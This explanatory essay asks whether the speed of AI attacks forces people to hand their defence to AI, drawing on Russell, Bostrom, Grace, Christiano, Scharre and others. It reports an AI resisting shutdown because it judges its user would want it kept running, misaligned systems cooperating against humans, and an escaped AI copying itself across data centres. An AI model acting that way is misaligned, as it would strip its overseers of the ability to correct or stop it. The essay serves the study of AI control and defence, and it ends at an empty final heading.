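# Does keeping up with AI decision speed force humans to hand their defence to AI?

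## Human coordination, its speed, and the comparison with animals

People who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) ask what would happen if AI systems became more capable than any human and some were misaligned, meaning that they pursued aims their developers and users did not intend. One answer is that humans would lose control of their future, much as other animals have lost control of theirs to humans. Critics reply that humans can see a threat coming and organise against it, which no animal has managed to do against us. But organising takes time, and software is fast. Whether the reply holds depends on whether humans can organise before misaligned systems take control, and on what they have to hand over to machines to keep up.

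### The animal comparison

The worry dates back to at least 1951, when Alan Turing predicted in a Manchester lecture that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. In *If We Succeed*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2022) reconstructs the reasoning behind that prediction: intelligence gives humans power over other species, and humans will build systems with superhuman intelligence, so they face the problem of keeping power, forever, over entities far more powerful than themselves. Russell defines power as the ability to achieve one's objectives whatever others want or do.

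In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, Russell called this the gorilla problem. In a passage quoted in a Cato Institute review of the book, he wrote that the ancestors of gorillas accidentally gave rise to the line that led to humans, and that gorillas now have "essentially no future" beyond the one humans allow them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used chimpanzees for the comparison in his 2015 talk *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?*. A chimpanzee is about twice as strong, pound for pound, as a fit man. Yet the fate of Kanzi, an ape that had mastered 200 word symbols, depends far more on what people do than on what he does.

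AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* (2024), a wiki page from a research group that studies the future of AI, breaks the argument into steps, which makes it easier to see where people disagree. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival or long-term prospects.) The first step, which few would dispute, is that humans tend to get the land when they and animals both want it. The second is that humans win because they are cognitively more capable, and the third is that a still more capable "species" would therefore win against humans. The second step is the contested one. As the page notes, elephants are much cleverer than moths, yet they don't dominate moths in any obvious sense.

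### What humans can do that gorillas cannot

Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, offers a different explanation of human success. She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average American of this century. Alice might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the oceans. Bob benefits from discoveries that other people made and passed on, and from much better means of coordination, such as banks and instant messages, where Alice had at most an occasional meeting of several tribes. On this account, a single clever mind achieves rather little. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of John von Neumann, a mathematician of exceptional ability.

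In *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, Magnus Vinding (2020) argues that a gap like the one between chimpanzees and humans cannot recur. Humans went from having no symbolic language or cumulative technology to having a great deal of both. A later species can improve on both, but it cannot repeat the step from zero. This matters particularly for foresight, because a chimpanzee cannot form a theory of human politics, whereas people can use physics, economics and game theory to work out roughly what a much cleverer agent could and could not do.

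Vinding also doubts that the best humans sit near the bottom of the scale of possible ability, citing chess ratings. A beginner rates around 300, the best human ever reached 2882, and estimates for a perfect player come to about 3600, so most of the range lies below the human champion. However, a modest lead on this scale can be enough to win a contest. By Vinding's own figures, a player rated 700 points below an opponent has a winning percentage of about 1.5.

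Humans can also bargain with AI systems. Grace (2023) argues in *We don't trade with ants* that we would gain from trading with ants, but don't because we can't tell them what we want or what we would pay. She guesses that a colony of a million ants could clean the floor of a small cafeteria for about five dollars' worth of food a day, which is less than a human sweeper would cost. People who expect nothing good from a superhuman AI sometimes point out that we don't trade with ants, but AI systems can communicate with us. Grace accepts that machines may one day do everything humans can, which would make a human offer worth less. It would probably still be worth something, since even an unskilled creature can agree to get out of the way.

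A speaker in Big Think's *We Need to Create a Skynet that Shares Our Goals* says gorillas could save their species only by ganging up on humans, which they cannot do. Humans can act together to pass laws, cut off money and electricity, and deny machines the rights that make power easy to accumulate. Grace gives some weight to denying rights, because a system that cannot own property, vote or draw a wage may gain little influence however clever it is.

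The coordination reply weakens the claim that humans would be as helpless as gorillas, but it is less persuasive when the opponent has the same abilities. Bostrom asked why chimpanzees never flicked humanity's off switch, and answered that humans "can anticipate threats and plan around them". He added that a superintelligent agent could do so too, and much better. Grace, who is far more sceptical of the case for catastrophe, also guesses that AI systems would coordinate better than people do.

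### Why speed threatens the reply

Coordination protects people only if they finish it before the harm becomes irreversible. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), a paper on who controls the most advanced AI, includes time in its conditions for meaningful human control, requiring that people be able to use their authority "while intervention can still change the outcome". An agreement reached a week after an attack takes down a power grid may help with the next attack, but it is too late to prevent the first.

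Human institutions are slow by design as well as by nature. A committee may need days to schedule a meeting, a parliament may need months to pass a law, and states often need years to negotiate and ratify a treaty. A program can try thousands of passwords in seconds. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which considers a century's worth of technological progress in a single decade, concludes that AI advisers might help a good deal across policy, but that the speed of human brains and the timetables of institutions would still hold back good decisions.

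Bostrom compared neurons, which fire perhaps 200 times a second, with transistors, which switch billions of times a second. This comparison of components overstates the gap between human and machine decision speeds, because an AI system needs an enormous number of operations to reach one decision. Physical steps, such as a delivery or a chemical reaction, also slow many harmful acts. The relevant quantity is the tempo gap, which is the difference between the time an attacker needs to do lasting harm and the time a defender needs to detect, decide and act. This gap can be huge in a computer network but close to zero in a contest over factories.

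In her essay, Grace argues that humans with AI tools may stay close to autonomous AI systems in ability, because the small delay of using a tool hardly matters in a large decision, such as when an investor uses a calculator. But she concedes that the delay does matter for brief, fast tasks, so autonomous systems might have a substantial advantage in "responding to rapidly evolving strategic situations", which include attacks.

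Gradual progress in AI would give people time to coordinate before an attack, but it would not make the attack itself slower. Vinding thinks it unlikely that a single system will suddenly race ahead of the rest of the world, and if he is right, governments have years to prepare. But a capability that took twenty years to develop can still do its damage in a minute, so people have to coordinate in advance, before they know exactly what they are preparing for.

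### The decision cycle and the person's place in it

Military writers describe a contest as a race between decision cycles. Each side observes the situation, orients itself (works out what the observations mean), decides and acts, then repeats this "OODA loop". A driver on a motorway does the same when she sees brake lights ahead, judges the distance, decides to brake, presses the pedal and looks again. In a fight, the side with the slower cycle keeps responding to a situation that has already changed.

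*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) treats this loop as the means by which coordinated groups keep control of their own actions. This connects it to the coordination reply, because a cabinet or a security team coordinates by going through the loop together. A 2026 opinion article in The Cipher Brief, a national security outlet, argues that AI can cut the time spent observing and orienting to almost nothing, but that the whole cycle runs at human speed as long as a person makes the decision. It claims that a rival who removed the person would be faster by orders of magnitude. The article doesn't measure that difference, but it cites an industry tracker that put the average time from the disclosure of a software flaw to its first observed exploitation at a year around 2021 and under a day in 2026.

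Delegation means giving a machine the authority to make a defensive decision without a person's approval. The degree of delegation depends on what role the person still has in the decision.

- In the loop, a person must approve each action. A banking app that holds a transfer until the customer confirms it works this way.
- On the loop, a person watches and can veto. A driver using cruise control leaves the speed to the car and keeps a foot near the brake.
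- Out of the loop, a person plays no part in the single action. An airbag inflates without asking anyone, and it would be useless if it asked.

People can be "out of the loop" when an action happens and still have decided beforehand how it should work. With an airbag, engineers decided long before the crash when it should inflate.

Most organisations now say they keep people in the loop. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), which draws on practitioners' accounts from several industries, reports near-universal agreement on this and a wide expectation that people will move from in the loop to on the loop as confidence grows. One participant, from defence surveillance, explained that national law makes humans responsible for lethal decisions and that this law restricts the machines more than any technical limit does. The same participant expected the legal framework to change rapidly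 in an active conflict.

A person's formal position also doesn't show how carefully they review an AI system's output. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) cites reports of officers in recent conflicts who took as little as twenty seconds to approve the output of AI targeting systems, mainly to confirm a demographic characteristic of the target. According to the Cipher Brief article, a reviewer who repeats the machine's work gives up most of the time it saved, while one who doesn't repeat it cannot verify the reasoning. The article allows that a quick check still catches some obvious errors, but a check that catches none adds delay without improving safety.

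### Reflex, campaign and policy

A defender can be too slow to make three kinds of decision, and it matters a lot which. Reflex decisions are about whether to block or allow a single action. Campaign decisions are about how to respond to an attack as a whole, including which systems to shut down, what to restore first, and whether to strike back. Policy decisions are about what to defend at all, and how much to sacrifice to defend it.

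Some kinds of defence needed reactions faster than a person's well before modern AI. Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, gave the standard example in an interview with 80,000 Hours. Since at least the 1980s, warships have carried air defences with an automatic mode, which the crew can switch on when missiles may arrive too fast for anyone to respond to each one. In computer security, *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) lists slowing a burst of logins with stolen passwords and cutting off a machine that is sending data to an intruder as cases. A wrong automatic response is more serious in essential services. *SoK* (2026), a survey of AI risks to critical infrastructure, uses the term "speed-oversight gap" for machine decisions that happen too fast for people to monitor and approve, and that may be irreversible by the time anyone looks.

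A campaign usually leaves more room for human decisions. Scharre imagines commanders in a future war of drone swarms as coaches on the sidelines, who can change the general instructions but cannot step into a single play. He is uneasy about even this much distance. Trading algorithms have already caused flash crashes, in which prices collapse faster than people can follow, and stock exchanges responded with circuit breakers that halt trading. In a war, there is no similar authority that both sides would obey if it ordered a pause.

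Human judgement seems hardest to replace in matters of policy. In Scharre's example, a government can tell an officer, "You're allowed to use force to defend yourself, but don't start a war", and trust the officer to make sense of it. His other example is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel on watch in September 1983, when a new satellite system reported five American missiles on their way. Petrov distrusted the new system, thought that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and learned that ground radars had detected nothing. He correctly reported a malfunction, with just enough time to keep a single alarm from settling a question of policy.

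The coordination reply rests mainly on campaigns and policy, since people don't bargain or vote over individual actions such as blocking a login. If machines took over only those fast actions, the reply would lose little. But Scharre expects the domain of machine speed to grow over several decades. He quotes Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, who asked how America would respond to a competitor whose machines made worse decisions but made them faster. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes the same pressure on military leaders to replace human operators, and suggests a treaty in which each state insists that its adversaries keep humans in control. Rivals would then be coordinating over speed itself, and they would have to reach agreement before the contest began.

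Defenders who keep a person in every decision risk losing, because the attacker may do irreversible harm while they are still deliberating. Defenders who delegate to AI can keep pace, but they then depend on systems that may be misaligned and could defeat them. They may also give up the human coordination that the reply to the animal comparison relied on.

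## Theory: when a faster attacker leaves no time for people

The first half of this dilemma, that defenders must delegate or lose, rests on four premises.

1. A defence works only if the defender detects an attack, decides what to do and acts before the attacker has done lasting harm.
2. AI will make attackers so fast that a defender who waits for a person's approval misses that deadline.
3. The defender has no way to meet the deadline except to drop the approval.
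4. Defenders who would rather keep the approval have rivals who will drop theirs, and they can't afford to be the slower side.

Hardly anyone disputes that defenders face a deadline. People disagree about how fast attackers will be, what defenders could do other than hand their defence to AI, and whether rivalry leaves them a choice.

### The timing condition

Security engineers worked with this deadline long before modern AI. Winn Schwartau, who writes on computer security, expresses it as P > D + R, where P is the time a protective device holds out, D the time to detect the attack and R the time to react. His example is a jewellery shop. The alarm goes off about a second after the robbers strike, and the robbers assume the police will take two minutes to arrive. If the window breaks at once, P is zero and they have 121 seconds in the shop. If the glass holds for more than 121 seconds, the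 police arrive while the robbers are still outside.

For AI it helps to split the reaction into deciding and acting, because a person's approval belongs to the deciding. The condition then reads:

*time to detect + time to decide + time to act < attacker's time to lasting harm*

The difference between the two sides is the tempo gap.

Delay helps defenders only after they have detected the attacker. *Here's How Real Security Systems Should Be Designed* (Purvis, 2013) cites a principle from Mary Lynn Garcia, who wrote a textbook on physical protection, that "delay without detection is not effective". The American military handbook *MIL-HDBK-1013/1A* follows the same principle. Designers add up the time an intruder needs to get through each barrier and move between barriers, but they count only from the first point of detection, so a wall climbed before any sensor detects the intruder adds nothing.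 The total should match the time the guards need to respond.

The condition also has to hold when the defender is least able to respond. In February 2014 a pilot hijacked his own airliner, informed ground control and landed in Geneva at 6:02 a.m. No Swiss fighter escorted him, because the Swiss Air Force did not fly before 8 a.m. on weekdays. The Swiss response was slow because the people needed to carry it out were not at work, rather than because an attacker had used a faster machine.

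### A worked example and three levers

This example uses invented figures. An intruder has entered a company's network and needs 30 minutes to find and destroy the backups. Monitoring software detects the intruder in 2 minutes. An analyst spends 15 minutes on triage, working out whether the alert is real and how serious it is. A manager takes 20 minutes to approve disconnecting the affected machines, which then takes 3 minutes. In the later cases, software does the triage in 1 minute and the intruder uses AI to work faster.

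| Case | Defender's steps (minutes) | Defender's total | Attacker's time | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People do triage and approval | 2 + 15 + 20 + 3 | 40 | 30 | Fails by 10 |
| Software does triage | 2 + 1 + 20 + 3 | 26 | 30 | Works, 4 to spare |
| The attacker speeds up | 2 + 1 + 20 + 3 | 26 | 15 | Fails by 11 |
| The company drops approval | 2 + 1 + 3 | 6 | 15 | Works, 9 to spare |
| The company keeps approval and has built barriers | 2 + 1 + 20 + 3 | 26 | 40 | Works, 14 to spare |

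The company can respond in three ways. It can speed up the steps around the person's approval, remove that approval, or slow the attacker with barriers built beforehand, such as separate passwords for each part of the network. Defenders have to drop the approval only if faster tools and better barriers together still leave too little time for it.

The levers often have to work together. Barriers that raise the attacker's time to 40 minutes would not be enough for the original all-human defence, which also takes 40. A barrier in the wrong place doesn't help either. If the intruder spends ten extra minutes on an outer wall that has no sensor, the attacker's time rises from 30 minutes to 40, but the time to detection rises from 2 to 12, so the all-human defence still finishes ten minutes late.

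Even a fully automated defence can be too slow. Without the manager, the company still needs 6 minutes, so it would lose its backups to an intruder who needs 5, despite having given up human approval.

### The person at the "decide" step

Even if detection, triage and action took no time, the company would still need 20 minutes to respond, because the manager needs that long to decide. A person at the "decide" step therefore limits the speed of the whole cycle, according to the article in The Cipher Brief, and better tools for the other steps cannot remove that limit.

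The article's main case is software repair. AI tools now find flaws and have started to write patches for them, and a person reviews each patch before it goes in. An industry tracker cited in the article projects that the average time from a flaw's disclosure to its first exploitation will fall to an hour during 2026 and to a minute by 2028. A review that takes an afternoon would then come too late. These projections extend a trend drawn from a handful of dates. They apply directly to patching, but they don't measure how long an attack takes, so a company can't use them to estimate how much time it has once an intruder is inside.

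The article limits its claim to decisions where the difference in speed between attack and defence settles the outcome. Its author wants people to keep making the decisions in planning, logistics and intelligence analysis. The article also notes that until a few years ago nobody had to choose whether to hand defence to AI, because machines could not complete an attack or a defence without people.

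The person could approve faster. Much of the manager's 20 minutes may be spent reaching the manager. Someone on call might answer in 5, which would bring the total to 11 minutes and beat even the 15-minute attacker. But if approval becomes too fast, the person no longer has time to review the decision. Even an unhurried approval can be empty if the person doesn't understand what they are approving. The Cipher Brief article describes a Microsoft programme, uncovered by ProPublica in 2025, in which engineers in China maintained American government systems and "digital escorts" in the United States entered the changes for them. The escorts often did not understand what they were entering.

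With a person on the loop, the software can act without waiting for approval, but the person must still notice a mistaken action and stop it before it does lasting harm. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report from an American AI policy group, argues that this kind of supervision collapses in real operations, because short decision windows and people's readiness to trust the machine turn it into rubber-stamping. That is plausible for a missile launch but less so for actions that people can undo. If the software wrongly cuts off an employee's laptop, for example, the employee can wait an hour for someone to reconnect it.

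War on the Rocks' *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, an October 2026 essay on AI in military targeting, accepts that Western armed forces cannot keep their present form of oversight at machine speed. It concludes that they should redesign oversight, and that allied governments should agree now on which judgements stay human. The closest precedent it gives is automated air defence, which works only within a narrow range of situations that people have defined in advance. A faster attacker does limit the time available for a decision, but people can respond by deciding earlier, as well as by deciding faster or not at all.

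### How fast attackers can be

The cap only matters if the attacker needs less time than a defence that includes a person, and that depends heavily on the target. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that Russian cyberattacks have in some cases taken down Ukrainian digital infrastructure in seconds, and that a conflict in cyberspace could unfold in minutes. Physical attacks take longer, and AI will not make missiles and aircraft fly much faster. Missiles might take 20 minutes to arrive, depending on the range. He guesses that a full exchange of missiles might be over within ten hours, and that even a rapid ground invasion would take days. A general facing an invasion can therefore spend hours on a decision and still respond in time.

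Slow attacks can still overwhelm people if enough arrive at once. If an officer needs 30 seconds to approve each shot and 200 drones arrive together (the figures are again invented), the officer approves the last shot after 100 minutes. Scharre expects future raids with thousands of drones and missiles at once, which would force defenders to automate even though no single drone is too fast for a person.

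Armies also have reasons to delegate that have little to do with speed. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine*, an opinion article on the war in Ukraine, reports that one Ukrainian brigade lost up to 70 per cent of its drone operators in a single week, and that frontline units are at 50 to 60 per cent of authorised strength. Ukraine ultimately aims for full drone autonomy. An army that is running out of operators may hand decisions to machines even if its remaining operators are quick enough.

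With engineered diseases, the defender's slow step is finding a cure. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) point out in *Superintelligence Strategy* that a pathogen copies itself while researchers look for a cure, and that many viruses still have none. Removing a 20-minute approval would gain almost nothing, because the defender loses the race at the "act" step. AI might help by speeding up the research, which would leave the decision with a person.

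Defenders also have more time to decide if they can still retaliate after an attack. The United States and Russia have built nuclear forces that should survive a first strike, and Scharre thinks it would be extremely hard to destroy nearly all of a country's submarines and mobile launchers at once. But a first strike could still destroy many missiles in their silos, which tempts governments to launch as soon as they have a warning, with only minutes to decide. The threat of retaliation also deters only an attacker that the victim can identify and that has something to lose. Hendrycks and colleagues expect AI-assisted attacks to be harder to trace. They also describe how an escaped AI system might spread copies of itself across many data centres, which would leave no obvious target.

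The best option would be to prevent the race. Hendrycks and colleagues propose that states deter one another from bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage the projects, through cyberattacks or, in extreme cases, strikes on data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Satellites can easily spot a huge computing site, so governments could take their time discussing how to respond. But the same paper gives reasons to doubt that prevention will be enough. An attacker needs only one flaw that the defenders have missed. Power grids and water systems also often run software with known flaws for years or even decades, because operators cannot interrupt the service or the supplier has gone out of business.

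### Dependence on AI against AI

Defenders may come to rely on AI even where people keep the last word. Cotra (2026) makes this case in *Could a company overpower nations?*, a 5 June post on her blog Planned Obsolescence. She argues that people will increasingly need AI to protect themselves from AI, just as police need cars to catch criminals who have cars. Software developers already use AI to find and fix flaws fast enough, now that AI systems can discover so many. Auditors may need it if AI makes fraud and market manipulation subtler, faster and more common. If intelligent drones could hunt down anyone anywhere, the police might need drones and AI surveillance to keep murder under control. Eventually every country's military would depend wholly on AI for protection against other countries' AI-run militaries.

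Of these cases, only the one about software describes the present. The rest depend on what AI turns out to be able to do. Needing AI is also different from delegating decisions to it. In the comparison with cars, an officer in a car still decides whom to arrest. In the worked example, the company depended on software for triage but kept its manager's approval. Cotra's argument therefore supports giving people faster tools more directly than it supports removing them. The two are hard to separate completely, though, because a manager who sees only the alerts the software passes on can choose only among those.

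Cotra calls such a world "extremely precarious", partly because misaligned systems in opposing armies might cooperate against the humans on both sides. Another reason is that, even if every system did what its makers intended, one company's system could become too capable for any other to defend against. The leading AI companies are now within a few months of one another, but if AI greatly speeds up AI research, a lead of a few months could turn into a far larger lead in ability. If Anthropic were the leader, for example, people might have to rely on its AI system, Claude, to protect them from Claude. Keeping several companies level would avoid this, but Cotra notes that a tighter race leaves each of them less room for safety work.

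Hendrycks and colleagues describe a more gradual route to dependence that needs no attacker. Once some operations run at AI speed, everyone else needs more AI to keep up. People lose the skills they would need to take over again, and switching the systems off becomes more expensive. Governments then keep automated defences because an army without them would be outmatched. In this account, authority passes to machines through small, apparently sensible decisions that each save some time or money.

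*The most important question nobody's asking about AI* goes further, predicting that within 20 years AI systems will make up 99 per cent of the workforce in the military, government and private companies, including soldiers, police and advisers. If this is even roughly right, people would have given up far more than the approval of individual shots.

### Delegation as a race between rivals

A state that could meet every deadline with people in the loop might still delegate to AI because it fears that a rival will. In a game-theory model of this choice, two states each decide whether to keep people in the loop or delegate. The table gives invented scores for one state, where higher is better, and the other state's scores mirror them.

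| | The rival keeps people in the loop | The rival delegates |
|---|---|---|
| Keep people in the loop | 4 | 0 |
| Delegate, if being the faster side pays | 5 | 2 |
| Delegate, if a lone delegator mostly adds risk | 3 | 2 |

If being faster gives a state an advantage, delegating is better whatever its rival does. The state scores 5 instead of 4 if the rival doesn't delegate, and 2 instead of 0 if it does. Both states therefore delegate and score 2, although both would have scored 4 if neither had. This is the prisoner's dilemma. The economist Kaushik Basu uses it in *Is an AI-pocalypse inevitable?* to explain why proposals to restrain AI may fail. Each company, acting in its own interest, helps bring about the worst outcome for all, and a country that holds back may fall behind another.

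But delegation also carries risks for the state that delegates, because its machines may malfunction or start a war by mistake. If those risks outweigh the advantage of speed, a state does best by doing what its rival does. Let *q* be the probability that the rival delegates. Keeping people in the loop then scores 4(1 − *q*) on average, and delegating scores 3(1 − *q*) + 2*q* = 3 − *q*. Delegating is better once *q* is above one third. So a state that would prefer to keep people in the loop has reason to remove them if it thinks there is a fair chance that its rival will, and the rival may be making the same calculation.

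The two games call for different policies. If delegating alone mostly adds risk, convincing evidence that the rival is holding back is enough to make restraint sensible. In a prisoner's dilemma, a state with such evidence would still do better by delegating, so an agreement also needs penalties. Good evidence is scarce in either case. Scharre points out that a country can count its rival's missile silos, but the role people play in the rival's decisions is hidden in software and procedures that no country wants to reveal.

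Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivalry to make governments accept risks they would otherwise refuse. They recall the Cold War phrase "Better dead than Red", and suggest that officials in an AI race might tolerate a double-digit percentage risk of losing control if the alternative were falling behind. By contrast, when scientists on the Manhattan Project feared that the first atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere, Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk at three in a million. Their own recommendations reflect this pressure, as Hendrycks and colleagues warn that armies may cede authority to automated defences but also call it increasingly essential to adopt AI-enabled weapons and to integrate AI, carefully, into command and control.

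Scharre gives reasons why the race might go more slowly. Armed forces are conservative, and in his view the winners in earlier military revolutions were usually those who found the best use for a new technology, even if others had it first. Officers also know that a system can pass every test and then meet an enemy who behaves in a way nobody tested. A machine that makes quick but bad decisions may lose. But he thinks what works on the battlefield will eventually settle the matter, and a single war could change many minds.

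If both sides delegate, they face a new danger. For example, two automated defences might each answer an attack within a second. If a faulty sensor on one side reports an attack, that side's system strikes an enemy that has done nothing. The other system detects this real attack and responds. After a minute there could have been dozens of exchanges, while officers on both sides are still reading the first alert. Scharre calls this a "flash war", after the flash crashes in trading. In this example, neither system is misaligned, and both follow their owners' instructions exactly.

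Nuclear weapons are so far an exception to the race. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, cites the 2024 joint statement in which the United States and China agreed that AI should not have the authority to launch them. Scharre adds that France and Britain have made similar statements. He also argues that such a commitment can survive without verification, because a government that thinks automated launch is unwise has no reason to copy a rival who tries it, just as the United States would not want biological weapons even if other countries had secret programmes. In the table, keeping people in the loop would then score higher in both columns. Keating warns that giving a person the final say does not remove the risks of AI in war, but the statement shows that rivals can refuse to delegate a decision even when they have only minutes to make it.

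### Which decisions the argument covers

The argument for handing defence to AI is strongest for reflex decisions in computer networks and against missiles or large drone raids. Harm can arrive within seconds or minutes, and a defender has to block or shoot many times. Even so, a company or an army should first check whether faster triage or better barriers would give a person enough time to decide.

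This theory applies only partly to campaign decisions. A hospital whose network is under attack may have to disconnect every ward at once to stop the damage spreading, but it can usually take a few hours to decide which systems to restore first. Campaign decisions are getting faster too. Scharre expected it to take 15 to 20 years for commanders to routinely read intelligence compiled by AI. According to War on the Rocks, the Maven Smart System, which runs on Claude, was already helping to generate and prioritise targets during the 2026 war between the United States and Iran. People still made the decisions, but the system helped set the pace.

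The timing condition gives almost no reason to delegate policy. Governments take months or years to decide what to defend, which barriers to build and what to agree with their rivals, and they mostly do this before any attack begins. But a government can choose to turn a policy decision into a reflex. If it programs its defences to strike back automatically, a false alarm could start a war before any minister has heard of the alarm. A state whose forces can survive a first strike does not need to take that risk, however fast its attacker is.

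## Theory: what delegation does to trust and to human coordination

An AI defender that acts within seconds can match an attacker's speed, but it protects people only if it stays loyal to them and is about as capable as the attacker. The second half of the dilemma is whether it will stay loyal, and whether people can still organise among themselves once machines make their defensive decisions.

### The strategy-stealing assumption

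In 2019 Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the work of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend), described a condition under which humans could keep their share of influence when competing with unaligned AI. His strategy-stealing assumption, whose name comes from game theory, is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to gain influence over the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that would gain them about as much. Suppose that unaligned AI controls 1 per cent of the world's resources and humans control the other 99. If the humans split into 99 equal groups, each group should end up with as much influence as the AI, and humanity keeps its 99 per cent. Each group needs to be able to find an equally good plan, but it doesn't have to spy on the AI or copy its moves.

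The influence has to be flexible, meaning that people can decide later how to use it, because they don't yet know what they want in the long run. Money is an example. An aligned AI could make the same investments as an unaligned one and pay the profits into a different bank account.

In his 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith separates labour from the values that direct it. When parents hire a security guard to protect their children, the guard does the work, but the parents' care for the children directs it. Carlsmith expects human labour to become wildly uncompetitive with AI labour, but human values could still compete if loyal AI systems did the work. A defence could then run at machine speed and still serve the values of the people it protects.

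Christiano listed eleven ways the assumption could fail and considered a lack of aligned AI the most important. If developers can build very capable AI but cannot give it human aims, building a cleverer AI is a good strategy only for someone who is happy with whatever aims it ends up with. AI systems may also be more united than people. A thousand copies of one system might pursue a single plan, while the 99 human groups compete with one another and waste much of their advantage.

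However, Christiano ended by arguing that the majority can stop a minority without copying it. Governments that control most of the world's resources could outlaw a dangerous system and cut off its computing power. Like the coordination reply, this works only if the majority acts in time. It would fail if a hidden AI disabled its opponents in a single strike before they acted.

Loyal AI would not remove this danger. In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, Seth Herd considers a world in which many people own AI systems that obey them. He describes the owners as facing a one-time prisoner's dilemma, in which whoever attacks first probably wins by hiding while their AI rapidly improves itself. Vicious owners might attack while better ones, who could do the same but don't want to, hope for peace. Whether the first attacker would win depends on how much a first strike can destroy, and an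 owner whose forces could survive one has less reason to fear it.

### An AI that defers to its user

A loyal AI defender may also lose because it defers to people who make mistakes. Many researchers want AI systems to be corrigible, meaning they accept correction and don't resist people who try to change them or switch them off. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about alignment, objected to Christiano that an AI which respects its user's short-term wishes will also respect the user's errors, while an unaligned AI can plan far ahead without having to accommodate them. He compared the user to someone playing chess against a superhuman program. The player may know that the opponent is getting into better positions, but can only respond effectively by handing every move to another program that plays directly to win.

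Christiano answered that the user's wishes could be much broader than Dai supposed. A user can ask an AI to make money while keeping the user in control of the business and its profits. The AI can then plan as well as any rival. If the user expects the resources that rivals are gathering to prove more useful, the AI serves the user better, by the user's own standards, by gathering those. It would act on what the user would want after reflection, which may differ from what the user asks for.

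Dai was not convinced, because a user might understand that rivals were gathering better resources and still be unable to match them while remaining in charge. He also saw a safety risk in an AI that acts on its user's considered wishes. It might conclude, rightly or wrongly, that the user would want it to keep running, and then resist when the user tried to switch it off. Christiano agreed that designers might want to enforce corrigibility as a safeguard, even where people would prefer something else on reflection.

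Christiano's answer deals well with speed, because a hospital manager can tell an AI to keep the network running and leave people in charge, and then let it choose its own moves. But the answer assumes that the AI is trying to do what the manager wants. She can't easily check this if she can't follow the moves, and the more freedom she gives the AI to interpret her wishes, the more she depends on that assumption.

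### Why good AIs might fail to stop bad ones

People may reasonably refuse to trust a defender with that much freedom. The abstract of Byrnes's *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (2022) lists this lack of trust as one of four reasons why good AGIs would often fail to stop bad ones. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work.) The other three reasons are an imbalance between attack and defence, limited resources, and the need to prevent bad AGIs from coming into existence.

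In this account, better cybersecurity, global coordination and more resilient societies are unlikely to solve the problem. The remaining options are extreme. People could forcibly prevent anyone from building AGI, rely on friendly AGIs that do not accept human correction, or build a massive defence system after a first catastrophe. Responsible people would be reluctant to use AGI so aggressively, and even a small mistake in carrying out one of these plans could be disastrous. For example, a friendly AGI that refused correction would be free to act quickly, but nobody could repair it if it turned out less friendly than its makers believed.

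The law may hold a defender back as well. In *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, Otto Barten and Sammy Martin (2025) point out that a defensive AI has a human owner who must obey the law, whereas a rogue AI can spread to any server it can hack and hire people with stolen money. They compare the forms a defensive AI could take. A private security company can protect its clients' systems but can legally do little outside them. A police AI can act only once someone has broken the law, and only in its own country. An AI army can act abroad, but it might start a war.

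Obeying the law also brings advantages, such as legal access to money and staff, public credibility and help from the authorities. Barten and Martin therefore leave open which side would win. They warn that an attacker may need to win in only one domain, such as biological weapons, to break the whole defence. They note that a defender's alignment matters more as the defender becomes more powerful. In a comment on their essay, Herd objected that such defences might work against AGI but not against a truly superhuman strategist, and would provide months or years of safety at best.

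These arguments are about defending the whole world against every rogue system, which is much harder than defending one power grid. A company that disconnects an intruder from its own network needs no new legal powers, and it doesn't have to trust its AI with anything outside that network. Byrnes's pessimism therefore applies much less to reflex decisions than to policing all other AI.

### A simple decision model

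A small model with invented figures can illustrate the choice between a slow defence and an untrustworthy one. Suppose an attack is under way.

- *H* is the chance of losing if people defend themselves at human speed.
- *A* is the chance of losing with a loyal AI defender.
- *m* is the chance that the AI defender is misaligned, which the model counts as a certain loss.

If people delegate, they lose whenever the defender is misaligned, and they sometimes lose even when it is loyal. Delegation is better if

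*m* + (1 − *m*)*A* < *H*, which is the same as *m* < (*H* − *A*) / (1 − *A*).

With *H* = 0.5 and *A* = 0.1, the threshold for *m* is 0.4 / 0.9, or about 0.44. If the defender has a 20 per cent chance of being misaligned, the total risk is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28, which is below *H*, so people should delegate.

The threshold depends heavily on how well people can do without the AI. If better barriers reduce *H* to 0.15, the threshold falls to about 0.06, and people should delegate only if they are nearly sure the defender is aligned. If faster attackers push *H* up to 0.9, the threshold rises to 0.89, and people would have reason to hand their defence even to a system that is probably misaligned, because they would almost certainly lose without it.

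In its AI strategy of January 2026, the US Department of Defense judged that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (quoted in CNAS, 2026). In the model's terms, the Department considers *H* high enough to justify a substantial *m*. CNAS, a Washington think tank, accepts the urgency but expects alignment to become more important.

The model overstates the risk of delegation in one way, because a misaligned defender might not cause a loss every time. It might lack the opportunity, especially if people have limited what it can do, or it might fight off the attacker for reasons of its own. But the model also treats all losses as equal. A company that loses to hackers can usually rebuild, while people who lose control to their own defence system may never get it back. If that second loss is worse, people should require a lower *m* than the formula gives.

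### What a rogue attacker reveals about the defender

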